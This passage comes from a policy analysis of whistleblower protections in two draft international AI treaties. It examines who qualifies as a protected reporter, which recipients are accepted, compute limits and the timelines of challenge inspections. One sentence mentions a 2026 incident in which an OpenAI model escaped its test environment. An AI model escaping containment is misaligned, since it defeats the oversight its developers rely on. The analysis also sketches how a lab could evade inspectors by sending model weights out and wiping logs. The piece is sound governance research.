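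Datan and colleagues cite Vanunu as an instructive case for societal verification, but his case also shows how little a reporting clause might achieve. Israel has never joined the NPT, so its weapons program did not breach the treaty, and a whistleblower clause in the treaty would not have bound Israel. Mirzayanov spoke out before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Both men went to newspapers, so even under the Model Convention they could have relied only on the general guarantees in paragraphs 6 and 7, not on asylum or immunity from prosecution.

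### Loyalty, hoaxes and closed societies

Supporters of citizen reporting used a 1958 opinion poll to answer the oldest objection to it, that people will not inform on their own country. The poll covered the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and India, and at least half of the respondents in each country said they would report secret attempts to make forbidden weapons. Scientists and engineers, who were most likely to know of such attempts, were more willing than others (84 percent compared with 69 percent). But the question was about "someone" in the respondent's country making weapons, and Portnoy pointed out that nobody knows how many people took this to include their own government. Respondents also risked nothing by saying yes, so the figures are weak evidence of what people would do if they faced prison.

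Rotblat's deeper reply was that people can develop wider loyalties. They already feel loyal to a family, a profession and a nation at once, and he hoped that education and the shared danger of nuclear war would add a loyalty to mankind. He believed scientists were closest to this because their work crosses borders. He may have been right, but scientists also built the weapons, mostly out of loyalty to their own side.

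The law would have to change as well as people's feelings. Most countries would treat a citizen's report to a foreign or international body as espionage or treason, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014). American law allows up to ten years in prison for passing on defense information that could harm the United States or help another country. Russia's 2012 definition of treason includes helping an international organization against the country's security. Bohn and Rotblat foresaw this problem, so they wanted the treaty to require new national laws.

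False reports are a more practical difficulty. Mistaken citizens could flood the authority, and a government planning to cheat could do so on purpose to discredit the system. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, checked each informant's credentials and perhaps punished deliberate lies. These measures would filter out many hoaxes but also exclude the frightened insiders for whom Bohn had designed his anonymous telephone lines.

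Portnoy was reassured by the example of the European Commission on Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the European Court. It had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95 percent without asking the government concerned to comment. He suggested a similar filter for arms control, in which the authority would pass each report to a rival state, which would compare it with its own intelligence. That might test the report's accuracy, but it would endanger the whistleblower, because a foreign adversary would receive the report, just as a prosecutor would allege.

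Citizen reporting is hardest in closed societies, where secrecy is strict and the state can punish an informant's whole family. Some writers in the 1960s argued that autocracies would produce more informants than democracies because they have more discontented citizens. Rotblat argued that a dictatorship that refused to join the treaty would reveal its intentions and face sanctions. One that joined, he said, would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more doubtful about China, whose consent any AI treaty would need. It expects Chinese leaders to see efforts to mobilize the public as a threat to domestic stability, though it thinks many Chinese experts might be willing to help analyze data.

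Partly for these reasons, recent work has moved away from whistleblowers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative redefined societal verification as states and international organizations using information that individuals and experts produce, such as social media posts and analyses of commercial satellite images. It ruled out "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". This avoids the charge of treason but gives up the inside knowledge that made the original idea attractive.

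Al-Sayed and colleagues object that the analysts who do this work are mostly in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study sites in countries that Western governments already distrust. Rotblat had wanted citizens to hold their own governments to a treaty. Al-Sayed and colleagues warn that without that purpose, societal verification may increase distrust between countries and destabilize their relations.

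## Who counts as a protected reporter, and what may they report?

Almost anyone could qualify as a whistleblower under the two AI drafts, including people who have never worked for an AI company. The drafts place more limits on what they may report. The Miotti draft covers "unlawful or dangerous" development but does not define "dangerous". The MIRI draft covers violations and plans for violations, and other dangers only if they threaten human extinction. Neither text is law, and no court has interpreted either, so a lawyer could dispute most readings of them.

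### The wording of the two definitions

In Article I(9), Miotti defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who reports unlawful or dangerous AI development practices to the state where they take place or to "a trusted international agency". The person needs no job, contract or inside position, so a stranger who overheard two engineers on a train could qualify. Peter Jubb's narrower definition, which *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adopts as its starting point, requires someone who "has or had privileged access" to an organization's information.

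Miotti's definition of a whistleblower includes the recipient of the report, so a person qualifies only after reporting to one of the two recipients. An engineer who has only complained to a manager, or who is still copying documents, does not yet qualify. An employer who noticed the copying could dismiss the engineer before the report and argue that the treaty did not apply. The MIRI draft has the same weakness, because it protects people who "provide" information but not people who are preparing to provide it. A national law could protect them by covering preparations for a report.

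Article X(2)(a) of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, protects "Covered Whistleblowers", a term that covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and "other persons with material information". It adds "Associated Persons", meaning family members and close associates who help with the disclosure or are at risk because of it. The list begins with "include", so it is not exhaustive. The draft does not define "material", but lawyers normally use the word for information that could affect a decision. The book-site version has the same list.

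Naming contractors settles whether they are protected, which national lawmakers still debate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats their coverage as a central question for AI whistleblower laws. Naming public officials matters because the secret project may belong to a government, and the witnesses may be soldiers or civil servants.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers it examined were employees of the organization at fault, so the broad definitions might help only a minority of whistleblowers. Reports of hidden chips could be an exception, because building and running a data center involves many outsiders, including hardware vendors and the technicians who install the cooling.

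### Seven people who might report

The table applies the definitions to seven people. Unless noted otherwise, it assumes that each person reports something the draft covers to a recipient the draft accepts.

| Person | Miotti draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI laboratory | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Electrician at a data center | Qualifies, but may have nothing reportable | Qualifies |
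| Former employee | Qualifies | Qualifies, though the list does not mention former staff |
| Engineer's spouse | Qualifies only by reporting too | Qualifies by helping or by being at risk |
| Participant in the violation | Qualifies, with no promise of immunity | Qualifies, but could still face prosecution |
| Journalist | Qualifies by reporting to an accepted recipient, not by publishing | Same |
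| Inspector reporting the international agency | Depends on the misconduct | Depends on the misconduct, and the agency itself has no duty not to retaliate |

Suppose an electrician wiring a hall sees hundreds of AI chips that the owner has never registered. The MIRI draft expressly covers reports of "concealed chips" and "undeclared data centers". Under the Miotti draft, the report must concern a "development practice" to be protected, and it is doubtful that storing or powering chips counts as one. Article V of that draft requires states to declare large concentrations of hardware, but failing to declare them is not AI development. The electrician might therefore need to know what the chips were computing, and electricians rarely know that.

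The MIRI draft lists employees but not former employees, who should still qualify as "other persons with material information". Article X(2)(b) cancels any non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement that would limit a protected disclosure, and it counts "loss of benefits" as retaliation. Both provisions would have helped Daniel Kokotajlo if he had taken a covered concern about OpenAI to an accepted recipient. Someone who left before the treaty took effect and knows only about conduct that was lawful at the time would find it harder to qualify, because they would have to show that the conduct had continued or that it posed a danger the treaty covers.

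The engineer's spouse may suffer as much as the engineer, for instance if the family's right to live in a country depends on the engineer's job. The MIRI draft lists visa cancellation among the prohibited forms of retaliation and extends the protection to relatives. It is less clear about colleagues. A colleague whom managers wrongly suspect of being the source is at risk because of the disclosure but may not be a "close associate". The Miotti draft does not mention relatives or colleagues, so a state would have to decide whether "appropriate protections" for the engineer include protecting other people.

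People who took part in a violation are often the best witnesses, and Scher and colleagues hope that some of them will be worried enough about superintelligence to speak. But Article IX of their draft requires every Party to punish prohibited research, and their commentary suggests that the penalties may need to be severe. Article X bans "civil or criminal actions" as retaliation. If a researcher spends six months on a prohibited training method and then reports the project, a prosecutor would say that the charges punish the research, and the researcher would answer that there would have been no charges without the report. The draft does not settle this. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention settles it by letting its Agency exempt people who confess early, and a similar clause would improve the MIRI draft considerably.

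Neither draft protects informing the public, so a journalist who publishes the engineer's documents would not be protected for doing so. The journalist would qualify by sending the documents to a recipient the draft accepts. If the journalist did both, protection would be uncertain, because a government could prosecute over the article and claim the charge was unrelated to the report.

An inspector employed by the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) clearly has material information, so whether the MIRI draft protects them depends on the misconduct they report. Article X expressly makes it a violation for a colleague to leak the names of whistleblowers, and taking bribes to overlook hidden chips would probably count as "evasion of verification". A report of theft from the CTB's budget would not qualify, because the theft is neither a violation of the agreement nor an extinction risk. Even when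 a report qualifies, Article X requires the Parties to prevent retaliation, and the CTB is not a Party. No clause directly forbids the CTB from dismissing the inspector. International organizations usually have immunity in national courts, so the inspector would have to rely on staff rules that the draft does not describe.

The agency in the Miotti draft could create a different problem because it would do its own AI research. Under Article VI it would study "highly powerful" systems, and states could lift the ban on large systems if the agency found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency might therefore want its experiments to look safe. An inspector who thought they were unsafe would be reporting dangerous development, and could go to the state hosting the laboratory. The inspector might also be able to go to another international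 body, depending on the meaning of "trusted", which the draft does not define. A report about bribery would probably fall outside the definition, since taking a bribe is not a way of developing AI.

### "Unlawful or dangerous" in the Miotti draft

The word "unlawful" may not cover every training run that breaches the treaty's limit. The treaty would require each state to prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, but a company that exceeds the limit breaks the law only if its state has passed the prohibition. If the state had not, an engineer who disclosed such a training run would be revealing the state's breach of the treaty, and the company could say that it had done nothing illegal.

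Miotti's definition also covers only "development practices", while the ban extends to use. Someone who revealed that a company was secretly still running GPT-4 would be reporting an illegal use, but the company would have finished developing the model years earlier. This looks like a drafting slip, and a sympathetic judge might read the phrase broadly, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career could not count on that.

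Alternatively, the reporter can show that the practice is "dangerous". Miotti defines "dangerous artificial intelligence systems" as human-level AI, superintelligence and any other systems that pose "severe global or national security risks", but does not define dangerous practices. A judge might count a practice as dangerous only if it helps to build one of those systems. But the phrase could also cover reckless conduct, such as skipping safety tests or leaving a model's weights open to theft. Under the narrower reading, an employee who reported poor security around a moderately capable model would have no protection.

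The Miotti draft sets a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, but this is a poor guide to what is dangerous. A single H100 chip running at the full speed given in the MIRI draft would pass it in about 12 days. The Miotti draft also permits systems above the threshold as long as developers follow safeguards. If every project above it counted as dangerous, employees could report colleagues for work that followed all the rules.

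### Violations and extinction risks in the MIRI draft

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI paper by Scher and Thiergart, proposed protecting people who report violations of international agreements. MIRI's 2025 draft covers "actual, attempted, or planned violations" and adds "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction".

Article X's examples of violations include "prohibited training or research", evading verification and falsifying declarations. Companies carry out training and research, so a company's secret training run can count as a violation even if the company deceived its own government. Without these examples, the company might claim that its run was not a violation, since strictly speaking only the Parties can violate an agreement between states. A whistleblower also would not have to prove what the company intended,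 because under Article II anyone who exceeds the training limits without the CTB's permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence.

Mistreating a whistleblower also violates the agreement, so a colleague's report of the mistreatment is also protected, even if the colleague knows nothing about the original violation. This could be one of the draft's more useful features, since coworkers often see retaliation that outsiders cannot.

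Research violations are much harder to recognize than oversized training runs, which an engineer can identify by comparing the run with a numerical limit. A researcher who is concerned about a colleague's new method must judge whether it would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation required. A division of the CTB would decide which restricted research Parties must monitor and which they must prohibit, and it could change these classifications. In urgent cases, the CTB's Director-General could change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days without the approval of the United States and China. Someone could therefore report, in good faith, work that had been illegal a month earlier but was now legal.

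The words about human extinction cover reports about countries outside the agreement. A state that never joined cannot violate it, so an engineer there who revealed a secret superintelligence project would have to rely on these words. They are less useful for other dangers. A model that helped an amateur make a biological weapon might lead to millions of deaths without threatening humanity's survival. An engineer who discovered this ability in internal tests could plausibly report it as a severe security risk under the Miotti draft. Under the MIRI draft, the same engineer would probably also need to show that the company had broken one of the agreement's rules. So would anyone who foresaw the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment.

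The draft also doesn't say how likely extinction must be for the risk to be "serious". Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, but they are discussing AI development as a whole, and one project might add only a small fraction of a percent. The draft focuses on extinction because their purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but a broader phrase such as "mass loss of life" would protect many more warnings and serve that purpose almost as well.

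Neither draft specifies what a whistleblower may hand over. If a researcher sent the CTB the full code of a prohibited training method, the report would spread the method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the Parties agree on limits that would let a whistleblower describe a violation but not transfer models, data or code. That seems sensible for training runs, where a schedule and a record of chip use would usually be enough evidence. In a dispute over research, the code may be the only convincing evidence, and inspectors might have to examine it at the laboratory.

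### Good faith, credible information and reasonable belief

Scher and colleagues require a whistleblower to act "in good faith" and to provide "credible" information, but they define neither term. Good faith requires at least honesty, so a knowingly false report does not qualify. Some courts, including the European Court of Human Rights, also consider the whistleblower's motive. The credibility of the information depends on such things as its source and how well it fits other evidence. A page from the laboratory's computer logs would normally be credible, while an anonymous rumor about another team would not.

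A reasonable-belief test also requires honesty and some basis in evidence, but it ignores motive. Suppose an engineer who has just missed a promotion sends the CTB genuine logs of an illegal run. The missed promotion is irrelevant under a reasonable-belief test, but if good faith includes motive, the employer's lawyers could spend much of the case on the engineer's resentment. Britain removed good faith from its conditions for protection in 2013, and employment tribunals there now consider it only when they set compensation, which they can cut by up to a quarter. A strict test of motive would be particularly risky because people often have several motives. In at least 87 percent of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, the whistleblower appeared to have a moral motive, though it was sometimes only part of the explanation.

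The tests can also treat honest mistakes differently. The CTB may authorize training above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology. An engineer might see a run pass the limit and report it without knowing it was authorized. A reasonable-belief test protects the engineer, because anyone in the same position could have thought the run was illegal. Under the MIRI draft, the employer could argue that the information was never credible, since the CTB could see immediately that there was no violation. Judging credibility by what the engineer could have known would be fairer, but the draft does not require this. The UN Convention against Corruption comes closer to requiring it, because it combines good faith with "reasonable grounds".

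Article X also uses "credible information" as the condition for a challenge inspection. Lawyers usually presume that a term has the same meaning throughout a treaty, which could hurt whistleblowers here. It makes sense to demand strong evidence before sending foreign inspectors into a country, but protecting someone's job should require much less. The draft also doesn't specify who would decide whether a report was credible enough to earn protection. It could be a national court, the CTB or the council on which the United States and China sit.

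Miotti's definition has no test of honesty or evidence. Read literally, it covers anyone who reports a practice that really is unlawful or dangerous, even out of spite, but not someone who makes a careful report that turns out to be wrong. The omission is odd because the previous paragraph of Article VIII requires states to report "suspected noncompliance". Adding "suspected" to the whistleblower clause and a reasonable-belief test to the definition would solve most of the problem, and a state could do both in its own law.

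### An engineer reports on day 7

The differences between the drafts are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose a company is training a new model on 2,000 H100 chips, worth about $62 million at 2025 prices. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company achieves 40 percent of this speed. The cluster then performs:

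2,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^17 operations per second

At that rate it reaches 10^24 operations after about 1.26 million seconds, or nearly 15 days. The company has declared that the run will stop at 9 × 10^23, just below the limit, but its managers plan to continue to 1.3 × 10^24. An engineer finds the real schedule and reports it on day 7.

| Days since the start | Total operations | What happens |
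|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 4.8 × 10^23 | The engineer reports |
| 13.2 | 9 × 10^23 | The run should stop, according to the declaration |
| 14.6 | 10^24 | The run reaches the limit |
| 19.0 | 1.3 × 10^24 | The run stops, according to the managers' plan |

When the engineer reports, the run has not yet reached half the limit, but the MIRI draft protects the report because it concerns a planned violation. The company has arguably also committed an actual violation, because Article IV requires an estimate of the total computation before a run of this size begins and the company gave a false one. Article X lists "falsification of declarations" as reportable. The CTB would have about a week to intervene. If the draft covered only completed violations, the engineer would have to wait until day 15, by which time the company would have a model at the limit.

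The engineer's evidence would still have to be credible. A written schedule showing 19 days of training is much stronger evidence than a manager's remark that continuing the training would be nice. The schedule could still mislead, though, if the company had reserved the last six days for testing the finished model, which uses the same chips but does not count as training.

The managers could not avoid the limit by stopping at 9 × 10^23 operations and calling the rest a new run, because further training of an existing model has its own limit of 10^23, and the remaining 4 × 10^23 would exceed it. If the whole project had been further training of a model that predated the agreement, it would have broken this lower limit on the second day.

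Under the Miotti draft, the engineer is in a weaker position. The run is not above 10^24 on day 7, and the definition of a whistleblower doesn't mention plans. The draft doesn't specifically require companies to declare the size of their runs, but the false declaration might be unlawful in itself if the national regulator requires them to state it accurately. Without such a national rule, the engineer would have to show that the run was "dangerous".

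The engineer could argue that the managers are deceiving the regulator in order to build a system that the treaty would ban as too risky. The company would reply that people had already used models trained with more than seven times as much computation without a catastrophe. Better algorithms weaken that comparison, but the company would probably still win the argument unless the engineer had evidence about what this particular model could do. The engineer might be safer waiting to report until the run became illegal, which is a perverse incentive in a treaty meant to prevent such runs.

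Even waiting might not help, because Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while companies do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. The draft gives no rule for converting between them. If a court counted every 16-bit operation as one 32-bit operation, the planned run would exceed the limit. If it counted two as one, the total would be only 6.5 × 10^23, and the run would never become illegal under that limit. A court that read the limit literally might count almost nothing, since few of the operations would be 32-bit.

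Scher and colleagues avoid most of this trouble. They count the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the company's chosen format, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not lower the count. But the switch makes the run faster, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as quickly. At the same 40 percent efficiency, the cluster would reach 10^24 in 7.3 days. An engineer who reported at the end of day 7, thinking the CTB had another week, would have left it less than eight hours.

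## Who may receive a report, and what happens to it?

Both AI drafts protect only people who report to certain recipients. These are the state where the dangerous work takes place or a trusted international body under the Miotti draft, and the coalition or any government that has joined it under the MIRI draft. A report under the MIRI draft could lead to a short-notice inspection within days, but only if the United States and China both agreed. The CTB would also pass everything it receives to those two governments, possibly including the name of someone who had reported one of them.

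### Which state counts under the Miotti draft?

Miotti defines a whistleblower in Article I as someone who reports to the state "within whose borders" the reported practices take place "or to a trusted international agency". Article VIII, which promises whistleblowers protection, instead refers to "the State or a trusted international entity" without specifying which state.

The difference matters when work crosses a border. Suppose an engineer lives in country A and works remotely on a training run whose chips are in country B. The engineer sees the run pass 10^24 FLOP and reports it to the AI regulator in A. The company then dismisses the engineer, who asks a court in A for help. The company's lawyers would say that the run took place in B, so only a report to B counts. The engineer could reply that part of the development happened in A, where the engineer wrote code and started jobs on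 the cluster. That argument is decent for someone who worked on the run, but it would not help a colleague in A who had only read about it in the company's messages.

The definition's condition about borders also limits Article VIII, because "whistleblower" is a defined term. In that article, each Party promises to protect whistleblowers who report "to the State". Read alone, this could mean that each government protects the people who report to it. Read with the definition, a strict court in A might protect only people who told A about practices in A. If the engineer reported to B instead, A could argue that it had never promised to protect people who report to other governments. The engineer would then have to rely on B, which may have ordered the run. Writing "any State Party" in both the definition and Article VIII would solve the problem.

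A report to an international agency would avoid the question of borders, but the Parties would still have to negotiate the agency's creation, which could take years or fail. In the meantime, the engineer would have to persuade a court that some existing organization qualifies. The UN Security Council is an obvious candidate because Article II requires governments to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to it, but it is badly suited to confidential reports. When private individuals write about a matter already before the Council, its rules provide for circulating a list of their letters to all fifteen members, and any member can ask for a copy of a letter. If the engineer had accused a permanent member, that government could read the letter and veto any resulting resolution.

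### When reporting is a duty

The Miotti draft also makes some reporting compulsory. Governments and civilian developers must share evidence of danger and suspected violations, as well as insights about dangerous capabilities. Military developers have no such duty. Article VIII does not specify who receives governments' reports, although governments would presumably use the leaders' hotline. Civilian developers would have a similar channel of their own.

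A company is therefore obeying the law when it discloses that its model can design pathogens, while an engineer who discloses what the company withheld is a whistleblower. This distinction is not entirely clear, because Miotti does not define "developers". If the word includes individual engineers, they too would have to report and might face punishment for staying silent.

The draft also does not specify who would receive reports made through the developers' channel. If a foreign government or a private contractor ran it, an engineer could comply with the duty to report but make the report to a recipient not covered by the definition of a whistleblower. A state that adopted the treaty could prevent this problem by giving people who are required to report the same protection as people who report voluntarily.

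### Reporting to any government in the coalition

The MIRI draft protects people who give information to "the coalition or a Party". The coalition consists of all the Parties and acts through the CTB and an Executive Council. The engineer in country A could therefore report to A, to B, to the CTB or to a Party with no connection to the run. The draft's commentary mentions a similar cross-border arrangement, in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

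"A Party" can also be a rival of the whistleblower's own country. A Chinese engineer could give the American government evidence of a secret Chinese project, and China would have promised not to prosecute this as espionage.

The draft does not specify which part of a government must receive the report. A minister, a judge, a police officer, an intelligence officer at a foreign embassy and the commander of a military laboratory all act for the state. This has the odd result that a soldier who complains to that commander has arguably reported to a Party, while an employee of a private company who complains to a manager has not.

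Accepting so many recipients creates a risk that a report will stop with the first one. Article IV requires a Party that discovers an oversized training run to tell the CTB, but Article X has no general duty to pass on what whistleblowers disclose. A government that learned of prohibited research in a rival country could keep the information to itself, perhaps to protect the source or to gain leverage in another dispute.

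### Employers, lawyers and the press

Neither draft names the employer, a lawyer, the press or the public as a recipient. The omission of lawyers is the hardest to defend. An engineer who is unsure whether a training method is prohibited would sensibly show the documents to a lawyer before going to a government. The MIRI draft cancels secrecy agreements only where they limit a protected disclosure, and talking to a lawyer does not count as a protected disclosure. The engineer would have to rely on national rules about legal advice, which may not excuse revealing classified material. Adding lawyers would pose little risk to governments, since lawyers already have to keep their clients' secrets.

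There is also a good case for including employers. A manager can stop a mistaken run within minutes, and many employees will tell a manager first whatever the treaty says. A company could dismiss them for it without breaching either draft. Some campaigners distrust internal reporting. Whistleblowers Blog's *Best Defense the Whistleblowers Bill of Rights* argues that telling people to report within the workplace first invites companies to intimidate witnesses and destroy evidence. This is a convincing objection to forcing people to warn their employer, especially about a run that will finish in a week, but it doesn't justify denying protection to those who choose to.

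The case for limiting protection is strongest for disclosures to the press and the public. Publicity could spread a prohibited training method. It could also create pressure for an attack, because the MIRI draft allows governments to act on credible evidence of a superintelligence project. MIRI explains that their options range from trade restrictions to, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. A false story about a secret data center could lead to calls for an attack before anyone had checked it, whereas a confidential recipient can check the claim first. Governments would probably also be much less willing to sign a treaty that protects leaks to newspapers.

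Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning whichever channel it goes through. The article criticizes American law for punishing workers who report to the wrong audience. In 2018, for instance, the US Supreme Court ruled that a major federal law did not protect an employee who had reported internally but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Someone who reports in good faith can easily misread such rules, and the employer benefits from the mistake.

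A further problem with an AI treaty is that almost every recipient in the drafts is a government or a body that governments control. Suppose the United States and China each had a secret project and preferred not to expose the other's. A whistleblower could report to a third government, but if that government was afraid to confront the two countries, the whistleblower would have no protected way to tell the public.

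European human rights law is more flexible here, as Iacob Guja's case showed. Harvard Kennedy School's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* describes the case as the first in which the European Court of Human Rights protected whistleblowing as a right. Neither AI draft would remove that protection for people in Europe.

A reasonable compromise would protect people who go public only if an official recipient has failed to act within a fixed time or the danger is immediate. That protection could exclude disclosure of technical details that would help someone repeat the violation. Most reports would stay confidential, and officials would have a reason to answer them.

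For this to work, whistleblowers would need to know whether anyone had acted. The Vance Center's *Review of International Standards for Whistleblower Protection* (2024) calls for varied and confidential channels with an anonymous option, a follow-up mechanism and published reviews of how well the channels work. The MIRI draft meets the first part of this standard by providing for confidential channels, with an anonymous option, at the CTB and in each country. But it doesn't require anyone to acknowledge a report, tell the whistleblower what became of it or publish any results.

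### From a report to an inspection

Under the MIRI draft, the CTB's Information Consolidation division receives reports and can compare them with the Parties' declarations and intelligence. If a report concerns a declared training run, the CTB may already have what it needs to check the report, because American and Chinese inspectors must approve such a run on site and the CTB can ask for copies of the model during training. Challenge inspections are more important for undeclared sites.

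Suppose the 2,000 chips in the earlier example are in an unregistered warehouse. As before, the engineer reports on day 7, and the run will reach 10^24 FLOP on day 14.6. Another government could raise a concern with the accused government under Article XI. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the government that raised the concern can request an inspection.

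The Council can also skip this exchange and consider an inspection immediately, either at a government's request or based on the division's analysis. The engineer cannot demand one. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The table assumes that the accused government uses all the time it is allowed and that everyone else acts immediately.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | If clarification comes first | If the Council goes straight to an inspection |
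|---|---|---|---|
| The report reaches the CTB | None | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| The accused government acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | Day 8.5 | Not needed |
| The accused government explains | 5 days | Day 12 | Not needed |
| The Council approves an inspection | None | Day 12 | Day 7 |
| Inspectors enter the warehouse | 24 hours | Day 13 | Day 8 |
| The run reaches 10^24 FLOP | | Day 14.6 | Day 14.6 |

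If clarification comes first, about a day and a half is left for the CTB's analysis and the Council's decision, neither of which has a deadline. If the company trained with 8-bit numbers, the run would pass the limit on day 7.3, before inspectors could enter by either route.

Asking for clarification also warns the accused government. In five days it could stop the run, truck away the chips (250 servers, at eight chips each) and start looking for the source. The procedure makes sense for a discrepancy in a declaration, which may have an innocent explanation. When the evidence comes from an insider at a hidden site, the Council should normally skip the clarification request.

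Even 24 hours would give a data center's staff time to remove evidence. Officials from another Party may watch the site during that period and search people and vehicles as they leave, so removing the servers would be difficult, but staff could easily send the model out over the internet. A model with 70 billion parameters, a plausible size for this run, takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about 19 minutes, and staff could then wipe the logs. The inspectors would probably still find the undeclared chips, but they might struggle to prove what the chips had computed.

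Both the inspected government and the one that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, who come from lists that the CTB maintains with the Parties. No Party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. This limit prevents harassment, but a government that was hiding something could try to use up its quota by arranging convincing false reports about empty buildings. The Council could raise the limit if all its members agreed.

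### How one government can block an inspection

The Executive Council's consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. If the warehouse were in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection, and China could do the same for one in Guizhou. Either could also block an inspection of an ally. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, and under the present rule each new member would gain the same veto.

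The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI names as the model for these inspections, has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an accused country cannot block one alone. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a good voting rule does not guarantee that governments will request inspections.

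The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* required only a majority of its fifteen-member council, so eight votes would be enough to send inspectors into the United States or China over that country's objection. This would be much better for a whistleblower in either country, but it would also give both governments a reason to stay out of the treaty. Scher and colleagues defend their smaller Council by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small group of decision-makers can adapt faster.

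After a veto, the other government would still know about both the report and the refusal, and it could investigate with its own intelligence services or impose sanctions. A government would therefore have much to lose by refusing an inspection when the evidence was strong, but less when the evidence was one engineer's account, because few governments would risk a confrontation between nuclear powers over that.

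The drafters could reduce the problem without enlarging the Council. If they copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's default, so that an inspection went ahead unless both members agreed to stop it, each member could inspect the other up to 20 times a year. The annual limit now mainly protects countries outside the Council, since the United States and China can refuse every inspection.

### Confidential reports that two governments can read

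Article X(2) of the MIRI draft requires the CTB to protect the identities of whistleblowers and their associates, and to disclose them "only when strictly necessary". Article X(4) requires it to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates" and not to "filter or withhold information" from them. Suppose a Chinese engineer sends the CTB a signed report about a secret run in China. The CTB should keep the engineer's name from the Chinese government under Article X(2), but hand it over under Article X(4).

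Lawyers usually try to read two treaty clauses so that both have some effect. The engineer's lawyer would argue that the rule on identities is more specific, and that the sharing clause covers information "relevant to compliance", which a name usually is not. The government's lawyer would answer that removing a name is a form of filtering. The engineer probably has the better argument, but the draft sends disputes to the Executive Council instead of a court, so the two governments entitled to the information would decide how much of it they receive.

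Removing the name might not protect the engineer. If only six people had seen the real training schedule, a government that received a copy would have only six suspects. To hide the source, the CTB would have to summarize the evidence or leave parts out, which is even harder to reconcile with a ban on filtering.

Scher and colleagues designed the agreement, including its sharing clause, for countries that do not trust each other, and they give special weight to American and Chinese efforts to verify it independently. Neither government would want to depend on an agency that could conceal evidence of the other's cheating, which is a good reason to share chip counts and inspection results but a weak one to share informants' names. MIRI cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as the example for the CTB's duty of confidentiality, but that agency's standard safeguards agreement prohibits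 it from passing what it learns to other states, apart from limited disclosures to its governing board.

Anonymous reporting would help, because the CTB cannot hand over a name it does not have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous channels for reports about secret AI projects, and Scher and Thiergart call for channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. The main drawback is that anonymous reports are harder to assess, since investigators need to question a source and judge what that person was in a position to know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes regular in-person contact between inspectors and staff, which would make questioning easier but put anonymity at some risk. An anonymous whistleblower who later lost a job would also have to prove that they made the report. The CTB could solve this by giving each whistleblower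 a secret code when they report.

Whistleblowers in the United States or China might be safer if they reported to a third country. The sharing duty binds the CTB but not the Parties, so if Norway had joined, for example, it could withhold the engineer's name and give the CTB only a summary. This protection would fail if national channels automatically forwarded full reports to the CTB, which the draft may intend when it calls for "interoperable" systems. Either way, the body meant to receive reports would be a risky choice for people in the two countries that do most of the frontier AI work.

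A one-sentence exemption from Article X(4) for anything that could identify a whistleblower would remove most of the conflict. The whistleblower article in the book-site version has no sharing clause, so the problem arose with the later draft, and MIRI has not corrected it since. MIRI's May 2026 summary mentions the duty to conceal anonymous sources and the two countries' independent verification, but not the conflict between the clauses.

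Scher and colleagues published a conference version of their paper on July 15, 2026. They acknowledge in it that verification could leak sensitive information. The conference version contains only the main paper and refers readers to the full version for the text of the agreement, so the November 2025 wording of Article X(4) is still current.

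## Can a treaty protect reporters from their own government?

A treaty can only partly protect reporters from their own government. Under the MIRI draft, governments would promise not to dismiss, prosecute or imprison people who report violations, and to offer them asylum. But a whistleblower could not take a government to court for breaking these promises. Complaints would go to a council that includes the United States and China, and either could block a finding against itself.

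### What each draft promises

The Miotti draft leaves the details of "appropriate protections" to each state. A government that wanted to hide its own project could set up an internal complaints office and call it an appropriate protection.

Scher and colleagues go much further. Article X(2)(b) of the MIRI draft requires Parties to "prohibit and prevent" retaliation. Its examples include employer actions, such as demotion and blacklisting, and measures mostly within a government's power, such as criminal charges, imprisonment, visa cancellation and restriction of movement. The list ends with "other adverse measures", which should include revoking a security clearance. In the United States, losing a clearance can end a career in secret work, and courts have generally declined to review the merits of clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

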